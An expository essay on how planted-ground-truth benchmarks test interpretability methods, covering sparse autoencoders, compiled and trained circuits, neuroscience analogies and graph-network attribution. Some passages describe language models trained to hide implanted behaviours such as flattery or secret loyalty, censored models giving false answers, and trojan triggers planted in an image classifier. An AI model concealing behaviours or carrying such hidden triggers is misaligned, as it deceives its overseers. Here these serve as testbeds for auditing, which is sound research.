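# What planted-ground-truth benchmarks can and cannot certify about interpretability methods

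## What a planted-ground-truth benchmark is

Interpretability methods try to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers design the network's training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A planted-ground-truth benchmark is one way to test whether a method's explanations are right. The experimenter builds a known answer into data or a model, runs the method without giving it the answer, and measures how much of the answer the method recovers.

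The target is the real system that people want to learn about, such as a deployed language model or, in neuroscience, a living brain. Transfer is the question of whether a method that does well on planted cases also does well on the target. Most disagreement about these benchmarks is about transfer.

### What the methods deliver, and why there is no answer key

A language model turns each word or word fragment it reads into a list of numbers, which every layer then revises. These numbers are called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

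A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers often assume that the network represents it as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations that can be present more or less strongly. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) reported millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The word "feature" has no settled definition, however, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without firmly committing to any.

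The same paper made superposition a standard idea in the field. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the network arranged them like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, which means that a reading of one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours.

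Superposition is the reason for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it approximates a list of activations **x** as

**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

where the **d**'s are the dictionary's directions and the z's are amounts, nearly all of them zero. For a sentence about fog over San Francisco, an SAE might replace a few thousand numbers with several dozen directions, one of them for the bridge. Training rewards a close match to **x** and penalises the use of many directions at once. The hope is that the **d**'s will then line up with the directions that the network itself uses. Training never compares the two, because nobody has the network's own list.

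Besides a list of features, an interpretability method can deliver a circuit, the part of a network said to carry out a given computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model produced "Sacramento".

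A method may also produce a plain description of a hidden behaviour, such as "this model flatters its users". Some tools for this are white-box methods, which read or change a model's internals. The logit lens, a simple example, translates intermediate activations directly into the words they favour, so it might show "Texas" partway through the model's processing of the Dallas prompt. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, as when someone questions a chatbot.

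All three kinds of deliverable normally lack an answer key. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, say that the "true features" of a language model are unknown. Validating a procedure for checking circuits would require testing whether it separates true circuits from false ones, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, observe that nobody knows the true circuits of the models that matter. Experiments like the Texas swap are real evidence, but Lindsey and colleagues still treat their circuit diagrams as hypotheses, and they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Plausibility is a poor substitute for an answer key. Sharkey and colleagues recount a case in which people gave the same directions in the language model BERT dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples.

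### The parts of a planted test

Every planted test has a generator, a planted answer, a method under test and a scoring rule. SynthSAEBench, which tests SAEs, shows all four clearly.

The generator is the procedure that produces the cases, with all its settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one artificial list of activations, their program first picks which features are on, using base rates that run from 40 per cent for the most common feature to 0.05 per cent for the rarest. It makes some features tend to occur together, and it arranges 10,880 of them in trees, where a child can be on only if its parent is (a golden retriever is always a dog). It then gives each active feature a strength and adds up the directions, scaled by those strengths. About 34 features are on in a typical sample. The program doesn't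 run a language model, but some of its settings come from one. For example, the average size of the activations matches a layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model.

The planted answer is the 16,384 directions and a record of which were on in each sample. The method, here an SAE, receives only the sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of 4,096 directions, since SAEs for real language models also have fewer directions than the presumed number of features. A perfect SAE that used one direction for each feature would therefore recover only a quarter of the planted directions, and a sensible scoring rule has to allow for that.

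Their rule pairs learned directions one to one with planted ones so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages the pairs' cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A separate score records whether each learned direction activates on the same samples as the planted direction it most resembles. Korznikov and colleagues use a simpler rule in their own synthetic test. They count the planted directions whose nearest learned direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8, an angle of less than about 37 degrees. That rule does not penalise an SAE for learned directions that match nothing. Two benchmarks with the same planted answer could therefore rank the same methods differently because they count different errors.

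A planted-ground-truth benchmark can also test the metrics used to evaluate interpretability methods. Researchers usually judge SAEs on real models by indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the planted features of SynthSAEBench to check whether some of those scores rise and fall with how well an SAE recovers the features. This check needs SAEs of known quality, which only a synthetic model supplies.

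### Four degrees of realism

Planted tests vary considerably in how closely they resemble the target. Synthetic activations like those in SynthSAEBench are the least realistic, because a formula generates them and no network computes with them.

The next step up is a working network that runs a known algorithm. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". InterpBench instead trains networks in the ordinary way while forcing them to follow a chosen circuit, so their weights look much more like those of naturally trained networks than Tracr's do.

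A still more realistic benchmark uses a real language model with an implanted behaviour, called a model organism after the fruit flies and mice of biology. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which produced 56 models. An investigator model examines each one with a given set of tools and submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any guess is correct. Tests of this kind assume that the organisms represent deployed models well enough for the findings to generalise, as *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) explains.

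At the top are natural cases, where researchers plant nothing but know the answer independently. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give true ones, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers assembled 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, and scored each technique by how many of the facts it brought out.

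The more realistic the benchmark, the less detail its answer key gives about the model's internals. The key to SynthSAEBench contains every direction and when each was active, and the key to a compiled network contains its algorithm. For an AuditBench model, the key is a short description of a behaviour, with no account of which internals produce it. For the censored models, it is a list of facts about the world, which researchers could not use to check whether they had found the mechanism of censorship. So the most realistic tests are the least useful for checking whether a circuit or a list of features is correct.

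Neuroscientists have a similar range of tests for spike sorting, the task of working out which neuron produced each electrical pulse picked up by an electrode in the brain. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, distinguish three sources of ground truth. Simulated recordings are produced entirely by a generator and correspond to synthetic activations. Compiled networks are also entirely artificial, but have no close counterpart in spike sorting. Hybrid recordings are real ones into which researchers have inserted known pulses, much as AuditBench inserts known behaviours into a real model. In a paired recording, a second probe inside or right beside one neuron independently registers that neuron's pulses. Paired recordings are the most realistic of the three, but Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues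 (2026), in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, call them exceptionally scarce.

The censored models are the closest thing interpretability has to a paired recording, but the two are only loosely similar. In a paired recording, the second probe measures when a particular neuron fired, which is also what the spike sorter outputs, but no such probe exists for the features of a language model.

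### What a score can certify

A score certifies something about a method when it supports a stated claim about the target. Korznikov and colleagues use "certify" in this sense when they ask whether the usual metrics can certify that SAEs learn meaningful features. A high score on the planted cases certifies nothing until somebody states the claim and gives a reason to expect the result to transfer to the target.

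People use such scores to support at least three different claims. One is that the method finds what is there, so if a deployed model has a secret loyalty, the method will detect it. Another is that the method does not report what is not there, so any loyalty it reports is real. The natural check on this second claim is a null test, in which researchers run the method where there is nothing to find and count its false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a small example with a BERT model whose weights were random. The model had learned nothing, yet a simple classifier using its activations could predict to some degree whether a film review was favourable.

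The remaining claim is that the method ranks above its rivals. This claim requires less to transfer, because a ranking can carry over to real behaviours even when the scores do not. For example, one tool might find 90 per cent of planted behaviours and 40 per cent of real ones, while another finds 80 and 30 per cent. Rankings can also change when average scores stay similar, and they may differ between kinds of data. When Magland and colleagues compared ten spike sorters, none ranked first on every kind of data.

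Which claim matters depends on the decision. A laboratory choosing between two auditing tools can rely on a ranking. But if it plans to release a model because an audit found nothing, it needs to know that the tool would have found a problem if there were one, because even the top-ranked tool may be too weak to do so.

A method can find most of the planted directions and still report many that were not planted. Suppose an experimenter plants ten directions and a method reports twelve, eight of which each match a different planted direction. Recall, the share of planted directions that the method found, is 8/10, or 80 per cent. Precision, the share of reported directions that are correct, is 8/12, or about 67 per cent. Suppose a second method reports only six directions, all different and all correct. Its recall is lower, at 60 per cent, but its precision is perfect. The second method scores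 slightly higher on F1, a common way of averaging recall and precision, by 0.75 to 0.73. The first method is still the better choice for anyone whose main concern is missing a direction.

All of these figures describe the planted case. If the experimenter runs the same method on a deployed model and again gets twelve directions, we can infer that eight are real only if we have some reason to think the method errs at the same rate there. Features in the deployed model may be rarer or more entangled, or may not be directions at all. Recall on the deployed model cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many features it has. The two numbers also don't show which two planted directions the method missed. If those were the rarest, and the dangerous features of a real model are also rare, then 80 per cent is much too high an estimate of the share of dangerous features the method would find.

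There are three main views of what planted tests are worth. The most favourable is that they are the only place where researchers can measure a method's errors directly, and that a method that fails on easy planted cases will also fail on harder real ones. Critics reply that a planted test largely measures its designer's assumptions, so a high score may mean only that the method relies on the same assumptions. A more radical objection is that a real network may have no single true explanation for a planted answer to represent. This objection draws on *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

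## The case for planting known answers

People who build planted tests argue that if a method cannot recover an answer researchers already know, they have no reason to trust it when they don't know the answer. Interpretability needs this check more than most fields. According to Sharkey and colleagues, its researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and several convincing interpretations later turned out to be false.

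### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The best-known version of the argument comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took a chip that engineers understand completely and studied it as if it were a brain. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game system. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. Their wiring diagram made it possible to simulate the chip accurately enough to run old games, and to record the state of every transistor at every moment.

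Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours, then ran the standard neuroscience analyses.

They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the contents of its registers (small internal stores) or does some arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most computer science students learn this as undergraduates.

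One analysis copied lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors made all three games fail. Disabling any one of another 200 made two games fail, and for 186 more, just one game failed. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which a particular game may or may not need while it starts up. None is specific to a game, so it would be wrong to infer, by the usual reasoning, that a transistor only Donkey Kong needs is a Donkey Kong transistor.

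Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of what the animal sees, and call the neuron tuned if the curve has a clear shape. In another analysis, Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The most likely explanation is that both the transistors' activity and the picture change from one stage of the game to the next.

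They also tried dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few signals that can be mixed to reproduce the activity of all the transistors. They chose six signals and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Some of the six closely tracked the chip's clock, and one tracked the switch between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but someone who had only them would not know that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

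The analysis of causal influence between regions shows most clearly why a known answer helps. It tests whether past activity in one region improves predictions of another region's future activity. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, the register where results collect. But for the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. On a brain, a researcher could not have told the correct result from the mistaken one.

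Jonas and Kording concluded that their results fell "well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding". They were also struck by how much the results looked like published findings about brains. The methods had produced the sort of output that neuroscientists normally accept, with no visible sign of failure.

Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from a processor to a brain, but many of the differences should make the processor easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can record or alter any part of it. If a method cannot cope with a simple processor, Jonas and Kording ask, "how could we expect it to work on our own brain?" They recommend that neuroscientists validate their methods on processors and other complex systems whose workings are known.

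The study has two weaknesses as a test. First, it had no scoring rule, so its verdict depends on two people's judgement of what counts as understanding, and it does not rank the methods. Second, the experiments were crude. Jonas and Kording say the lesion study would have been far more meaningful if they could have controlled which code the chip was running. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the experiments rather than the methods. Later benchmarks for neural networks addressed the first weakness by giving the answer in a form that a program can use to score results.

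### Compiling a program into a network

The Tracr compiler supplies such answers. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Tracr is meant to provide the familiar shapes, in the form of models whose mechanisms are already known.

It starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the two main parts of a transformer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens up to each position that are "x". It marks every "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, then, for each position, selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks. On the input "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

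The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then turns each operation into a piece of a network, using MLP layers for calculations at a single position and attention heads for operations that gather information from other positions. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on. Finally, it gives every variable its own directions in the activations and writes out the weights.

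For the "x" program, the result is a network whose activations are lists of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. If an interpretability method reports that some other component computes the fraction, that report is wrong, and checking it requires no judgement.

Such a network looks unnatural. Every variable has its own directions, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression step that squeezes the activations into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It had switched to a different way of encoding where each number should go.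 The original program no longer described the network exactly, so the answer key was now partly wrong.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench is an attempt to get realistic weights while keeping the underlying algorithm known. Gupta and colleagues train its networks with a method they call Strict Interchange Intervention Training. The method starts from a high-level causal model, which is a diagram of the intended algorithm's variables and how they depend on one another. For 85 of the benchmark's 86 networks, the causal model comes from a Tracr program. The researchers assign each variable to a component of an untrained transformer, such as an attention head, and then train the transformer to make that component play the variable's role.

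It does so by swapping activations between inputs. The training program picks two inputs, a base and a source. It runs the high-level model on the base, but gives one variable the value it would have had on the source. It makes the same swap in the transformer by replacing the activations of the assigned component. If the component really does the variable's job, the two outputs will agree. The training penalises any disagreement:

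L(swap) = Loss( H(b; V ← s), N(b; K ← s) )

Here H is the high-level model, N is the transformer, b is the base and s is the source. V is the variable and K is the component assigned to it. The arrow means the item on its left takes the value it would have on the source.

This penalty, which earlier researchers had already used, does not by itself prevent components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2. Component A, the only one in the circuit, computes 3x + 2, while B adds x and C subtracts x. B and C cancel out, so the network is right on every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping A changes the output from 5 to 14, as it should. But swapping B alone changes the output from 5 to 8. B therefore affects the output even though the answer key lists it as irrelevant, so a method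 that correctly reported B would lose marks.

The strict version closes the loophole by also swapping components that have no assigned variable. If U is such a component and y is the correct output for the base, the extra penalty is

L(strict) = Loss( y, N(b; U ← s) )

One penalty pushes the network to give the same answer whatever happens to U. Another, Loss( y, N(b) ), keeps the network accurate when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of swap test every time on a separate set of inputs.

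Gupta and colleagues then checked the circuits. Without the strictness penalty, components outside the circuit often affected the output. The penalty nearly eliminated this effect when the researchers swapped activations between inputs or replaced them with their averages. But in one network, which compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, setting the activations of the median component outside the circuit to zero noticeably changed the output on 75 per cent of inputs. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, since it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Still, Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may mean their circuits are not entirely correct. Even a planted circuit is therefore known to be right only for certain kinds of intervention.

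### How the circuit-finding methods scored

In 2024 Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks. Each method scores every connection between components by how likely it is to be in the circuit. The benchmark then measures AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the real circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

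ACDC works backwards through the network, testing connections one at a time and cutting those that make little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off while preserving the network's behaviour, and a variant does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of all connections at once from gradients, the same slopes that guide a network's training. The fifth method uses integrated gradients, which improves these estimates by averaging the gradients at several points.

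ACDC scored higher than the original form of subnetwork probing in about 74 per cent of random pairs of scores, one from each method (p ≈ 0.0004). It scored higher than plain edge attribution patching in 91 per cent of pairs, but there was no clear difference between ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

An earlier comparison had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. The most popular of these is the circuit that predicts indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave an apple to", the model should supply "Mary". When Gupta and colleagues tested the published circuit, some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it. Nobody can be sure that this circuit is complete, so a method may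 score low against it because of errors in the circuit. Planting settled a comparison that hand-found circuits had left open, which is probably the best practical argument for it.

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Small gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, which both depend on gradients, did badly. If so, their low scores partly reflect how the circuits were planted.

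*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) complicates the ranking further. It tested circuit-finding methods on four real language models and on one network with a planted circuit for the indirect-object task, trained in the style of InterpBench. The real models have no known correct circuit, so *MIB* measured faithfulness. It kept the proposed circuit intact, replaced all other activations with those from a different prompt, and measured how far the resulting behaviour departed from the full model's. It repeated this for circuits of many sizes and combined the results into one number, where 0 is perfect.

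| Method | Planted network (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (departure from full model, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, using another prompt's activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with integrated gradients at each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 |

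Exact patching measures the effect of each connection directly, while attribution patching only estimates it. Exact patching did worse than random scores on the planted network but better than every other method on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it was so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. They also suggest that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither suggestion explains why it did so well on GPT-2 Small.

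This is not a clean test of transfer, because the two columns measure different things and one planted network is a tiny sample. But a laboratory that chose a method from the planted column alone would have rejected exact patching. It would also have preferred average activations to another prompt's activations, although average activations are a much worse choice on GPT-2 Small.

These figures are baselines from early 2025 and don't show what the best methods can do today. Entrants to a competition later that year improved on them. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

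### Planted bugs for people to find

A correct circuit is of little use if nobody can learn anything from it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested usefulness more directly by planting bugs and measuring whether interpretability tools helped people find them.

The bugs were trojans, hidden associations that make a network give a chosen wrong output whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. Casper and colleagues implanted 12 in an image classifier by tampering with a small share of its training images or their labels. Four were triggered by a small patch. For example, a smiley emoji pasted anywhere on a picture made the network classify it as a bullfrog. Four others were triggered by the visual style of the whole picture, and the last four by ordinary objects. A photograph that happened to contain a fork, for example,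 was often classified as a cicada.

The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's decision. They made the task easy by supplying images that already contained a patch trigger, so the tools only had to highlight the patch. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using the network.

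Someone looking for an unknown bug doesn't have images of the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine tools that generate images from scratch to provoke a given output, including two they had invented. They showed the results to 1,000 people, with a separate group of 100 for each tool and another for all nine together. Each person tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. People were right 47 per cent of the time with the best single tool and 49 per cent with all nine. With TABOR, a tool designed specifically to recover trojans, they were right 18 per cent of the time.

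These averages hide large differences between bugs. With the best tool, 99 per cent of people identified a sandwich as the trigger, but only 1 per cent identified the style of a jaguar's coat. For the four style trojans, people who saw the output of all nine tools were right between 4 and 12 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same tools would have looked quite good on a benchmark whose triggers were all ordinary objects.

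More recent benchmarks have extended planting to the hidden behaviours of language models (AuditBench) and to the features that sparse autoencoders look for (SynthSAEBench).

### The lower-bound argument

All of these benchmarks are far simpler than the systems people care about. Their builders acknowledge this but argue that the simplicity makes a method's failure more damning. Gupta and colleagues state that if a technique cannot find accurate circuits in InterpBench, it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

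1. The answer key for the planted case is correct, and the scoring rule measures what we want from the method.
2. The method scores badly on the planted case.
3. The planted case is easier than the target in every respect that matters to the method.
4. If a method fails on one case, it will also fail on any case that is harder for it in every such respect.
5. Therefore, the method will fail on the target.

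The argument supports rejecting a method that fails, but it gives no reason to trust one that passes. Lindner and colleagues accordingly describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A compiled network stores each variable in its own entries of the activation list, so a method that read those entries one by one could do very well on it and still be close to useless on a real model, where features overlap.

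Premise 1 can be false, as the compressed sorting network showed, but builders can check their answer keys and often do. Premise 2 is just an observation, and premise 4 is close to true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on premise 3.

There is some evidence that networks with planted circuits are easier to interpret than language models. InterpBench's networks are very small and each performs a single task, whereas a language model performs a great many. ACDC also generally found circuits more easily in Tracr's networks than in InterpBench's, which look more natural, so difficulty does seem to rise with realism, at least for this method. Gupta and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, with no planted circuit. They removed the parts of each network that ACDC marked as irrelevant and measured how accurate the network remained as they made ACDC more or less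 selective. Across five tasks, the results for InterpBench's networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for the ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's. This is decent evidence that InterpBench's networks are a fair test of ACDC, although the ordinary networks were just as small.

A simpler case is not always an easier one. A program that recognises faces in photographs may fail completely on stick figures because they lack the shading and texture it relies on. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some interpretability methods might similarly rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. For example, InterpBench's networks are smaller than a real language model and simpler in other respects, but their small gradients may have made them harder to analyse with a method that depends on gradients.

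Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a clearer case. They need many features to separate, and InterpBench's networks have very few. Gupta and colleagues therefore left SAEs out of their evaluation, reasoning that the results would mean little. In effect, they judged that premise 3 was false for SAEs.

Casper and colleagues are even more cautious. They think trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because implanting one tends to link trigger and output unusually strongly. By the lower-bound argument, a tool's failure to find trojans should therefore count heavily against it. Yet they are unsure how strong this evidence is, since they used only 12 trojans and a single multiple-choice format. Their doubt is mostly about premise 1, because a tool might give an expert a useful lead without enabling a member of the public to pick the right picture out of eight.

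Failing a planted test counts against a method in general only if the planted case supplies what the method needs in order to work. InterpBench probably does this for ACDC, so a failure there would count. For a method that uses gradients, I would want to see it fail on networks with normal gradients before giving up on it.

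## The case that a planted test measures its designer's assumptions

Some researchers who favour planted tests are still wary of high scores. The test's designer decides how common each planted item is, how strongly it shows and what surrounds it. A method may score well only because it suits those decisions.

### Realistic or known, but not both

Zach Furman described the problem as a dilemma in an online exchange about research standards. He had argued that interpretability researchers should not copy the habits of mainstream machine learning, where public benchmarks quickly expose bad ideas. Interpretability lacks such benchmarks, he said, so its researchers must design their own safeguards against fooling themselves. A researcher who worked on InterpBench asked in reply why the field shouldn't require methods to recover known answers from model organisms. Researchers could then concentrate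 on making the organisms realistic enough, instead of having to address every possible source of doubt.

Furman agreed that this was a good research direction, but he thought the builder of such a benchmark always faces a choice:

- Train the network realistically, and nobody knows whether it learned the algorithm that the builder expected.
- Force the network to learn a particular algorithm, and the builder has to worry about whether the algorithm and the forcing are realistic.

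The InterpBench author argued that researchers can't simply push up a score on InterpBench as they can on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. But he thought it plausible that a better-executed version could drive progress by giving researchers a score to improve.

The argument depends on whether anyone can tell when a model organism is realistic enough. Comparing a planted circuit with natural ones would require knowing the natural ones, which the methods are supposed to discover. InterpBench partly avoided this problem by comparing planted and ordinary networks in a way that didn't require knowing the ordinary networks' circuits, but that check covers only ACDC.

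### How the mix of cases changes a score

Even if every planted feature were perfectly realistic, a benchmark could still mislead by containing the wrong mix of them. Suppose a method recovers 95 per cent of common features, meaning those that are active on many inputs, and 5 per cent of rare ones. If *p* is the share of features that are common, then

recall = 0.95 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a benchmark and a target each have 1,000 features, but 90 per cent of the benchmark's features are common and only 10 per cent of the target's are.

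| | Common features found | Rare features found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 855 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 86% |
| Target | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 14% |

The method is exactly as good at each kind of feature as before. The whole drop from 86 to 14 per cent comes from the change in the mix of features.

The mix of features also affects how methods rank. A rival that recovers 60 per cent of each kind would score lower than this method on the benchmark (60 per cent against 86) but higher on the target (60 against 14). The two methods tie when about 61 per cent of features are common, so a designer who chooses a mix above or below that point also chooses which method wins, probably without knowing it.

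Nobody knows the right mix for a language model, and SynthSAEBench's base rates are a reasonable guess. Planted features could also differ from the target's features in ways other than frequency. If a rare feature in the target is harder to find than an equally rare planted one, the 5 per cent will be wrong as well as the mix.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Researchers who study feature attribution have long documented the first horn of Furman's dilemma. Attribution methods, such as the saliency tools that Casper and colleagues tested on trojans, score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. In this literature, a "feature" is a piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, not a direction in the activations.

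The usual planted test starts with a dataset whose labels follow a known rule. The experimenter trains a network on it and checks whether an attribution method highlights the inputs used in the rule. But the rule describes the data, while the method is supposed to describe the network. A network can label every example correctly and still rely on different inputs from those in the rule.

Researchers working on graph networks recognised this early. These networks take in nodes and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Zorro* (2021) describes a "ground-truth dilemma" in which collecting the correct explanation of a prediction would be like asking the trained model what it was thinking. The standard workaround was to attach a small pattern, called a motif, to a random graph, train a network to detect it, and treat the motif as the correct explanation.

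Faber and colleagues criticised that practice in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to a summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they identified several ways such a test can be unfair. A network that must distinguish motif A from motif B may detect only B and output "A" whenever B is absent. Motif A then plays no part in its decisions, so a method that correctly leaves it out scores lower. A network may also need only part of a motif, or may be too poorly trained to have learned the rule. A trivial method, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, can also score well without revealing anything about the network.

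*GraphFramEx* included a trivial method, personalised PageRank, in its comparison. PageRank scores nodes by their position in the graph, without using the neural network it is supposed to explain. It did best on the synthetic benchmarks, while methods based on the network's gradients did better on tasks with complex graph structure.

Faber and colleagues still recommended synthetic data with planted answers, and built three replacement tests meant to avoid these problems. In one, a node's class depends on how far it is from an infected node, and the path of infection is the correct explanation. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses this test, but only for nodes with a single possible path, because the answer is otherwise ambiguous.

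In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on four planted datasets, and every network classified every graph correctly. In one dataset, some graphs had a "house" attached (a square with a triangular roof) and the rest had a ring of five nodes. A house has six connections and a ring has five, so graphs with a house average 2.08 connections per node and the others average 2. A network can use that average to classify every graph correctly without recognising a house.

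One of the three networks seems to have done so. When Fontanesi and colleagues applied an attribution method called CAM to it, CAM scored an AUROC of 0.77 against the planted answer, but 1 against the answer implied by the averaging rule, the set of well-connected nodes. Three of the four datasets, all common benchmarks, contained this unplanned second rule. Anyone who scored CAM only against the planted answer would have wrongly concluded that CAM had made an error.

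This reasoning is somewhat circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues worked out what the networks had learned by using the kind of method that the datasets are meant to test. On one dataset, two attribution methods disagreed about which rule a network followed. But the existence of the second rule follows from arithmetic, and it is enough to show that perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which rule a network has learned.

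A network may detect a planted pattern with nearly perfect accuracy without having learned the rule its designer intended. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a network that was 99.64 per cent accurate at detecting a planted motif of four fully connected nodes, but had apparently learned a looser rule that seven other motifs also satisfied.

### Controlling what the network learns

An obvious response is to check the network's rule before testing any method on it. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark called SMERF to do this for image classifiers. In the paper's example, a network that identifies baseball bats might rely on the presence of a player and a glove instead of the bat. A test that assumes the network uses the bat would then penalise a method for correctly highlighting the glove.

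SMERF replaces the photographs with small black images. Each image has an A, a B or no letter, and may have a large box, a small box, both or neither, which gives 12 combinations. Suppose the intended rule is "answer yes only if both boxes are present". Kim and colleagues label the 12 groups of images accordingly, train a network, and then test it on new images from every group. Some groups differ in just one object, so comparing the network's answers between them shows whether that object affects the answer. If the network is almost always right in every group, it must be using the boxes and ignoring the letter.

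They did this for seven rules and ran leading saliency methods on the resulting networks. A method passed on a group of images if more than half of the importance it assigned fell on the relevant objects. When a single object determined the answer, most methods passed on average. When the answer depended on several objects, only one method passed in every group, and only for one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object in the image, whichever rule the network followed.

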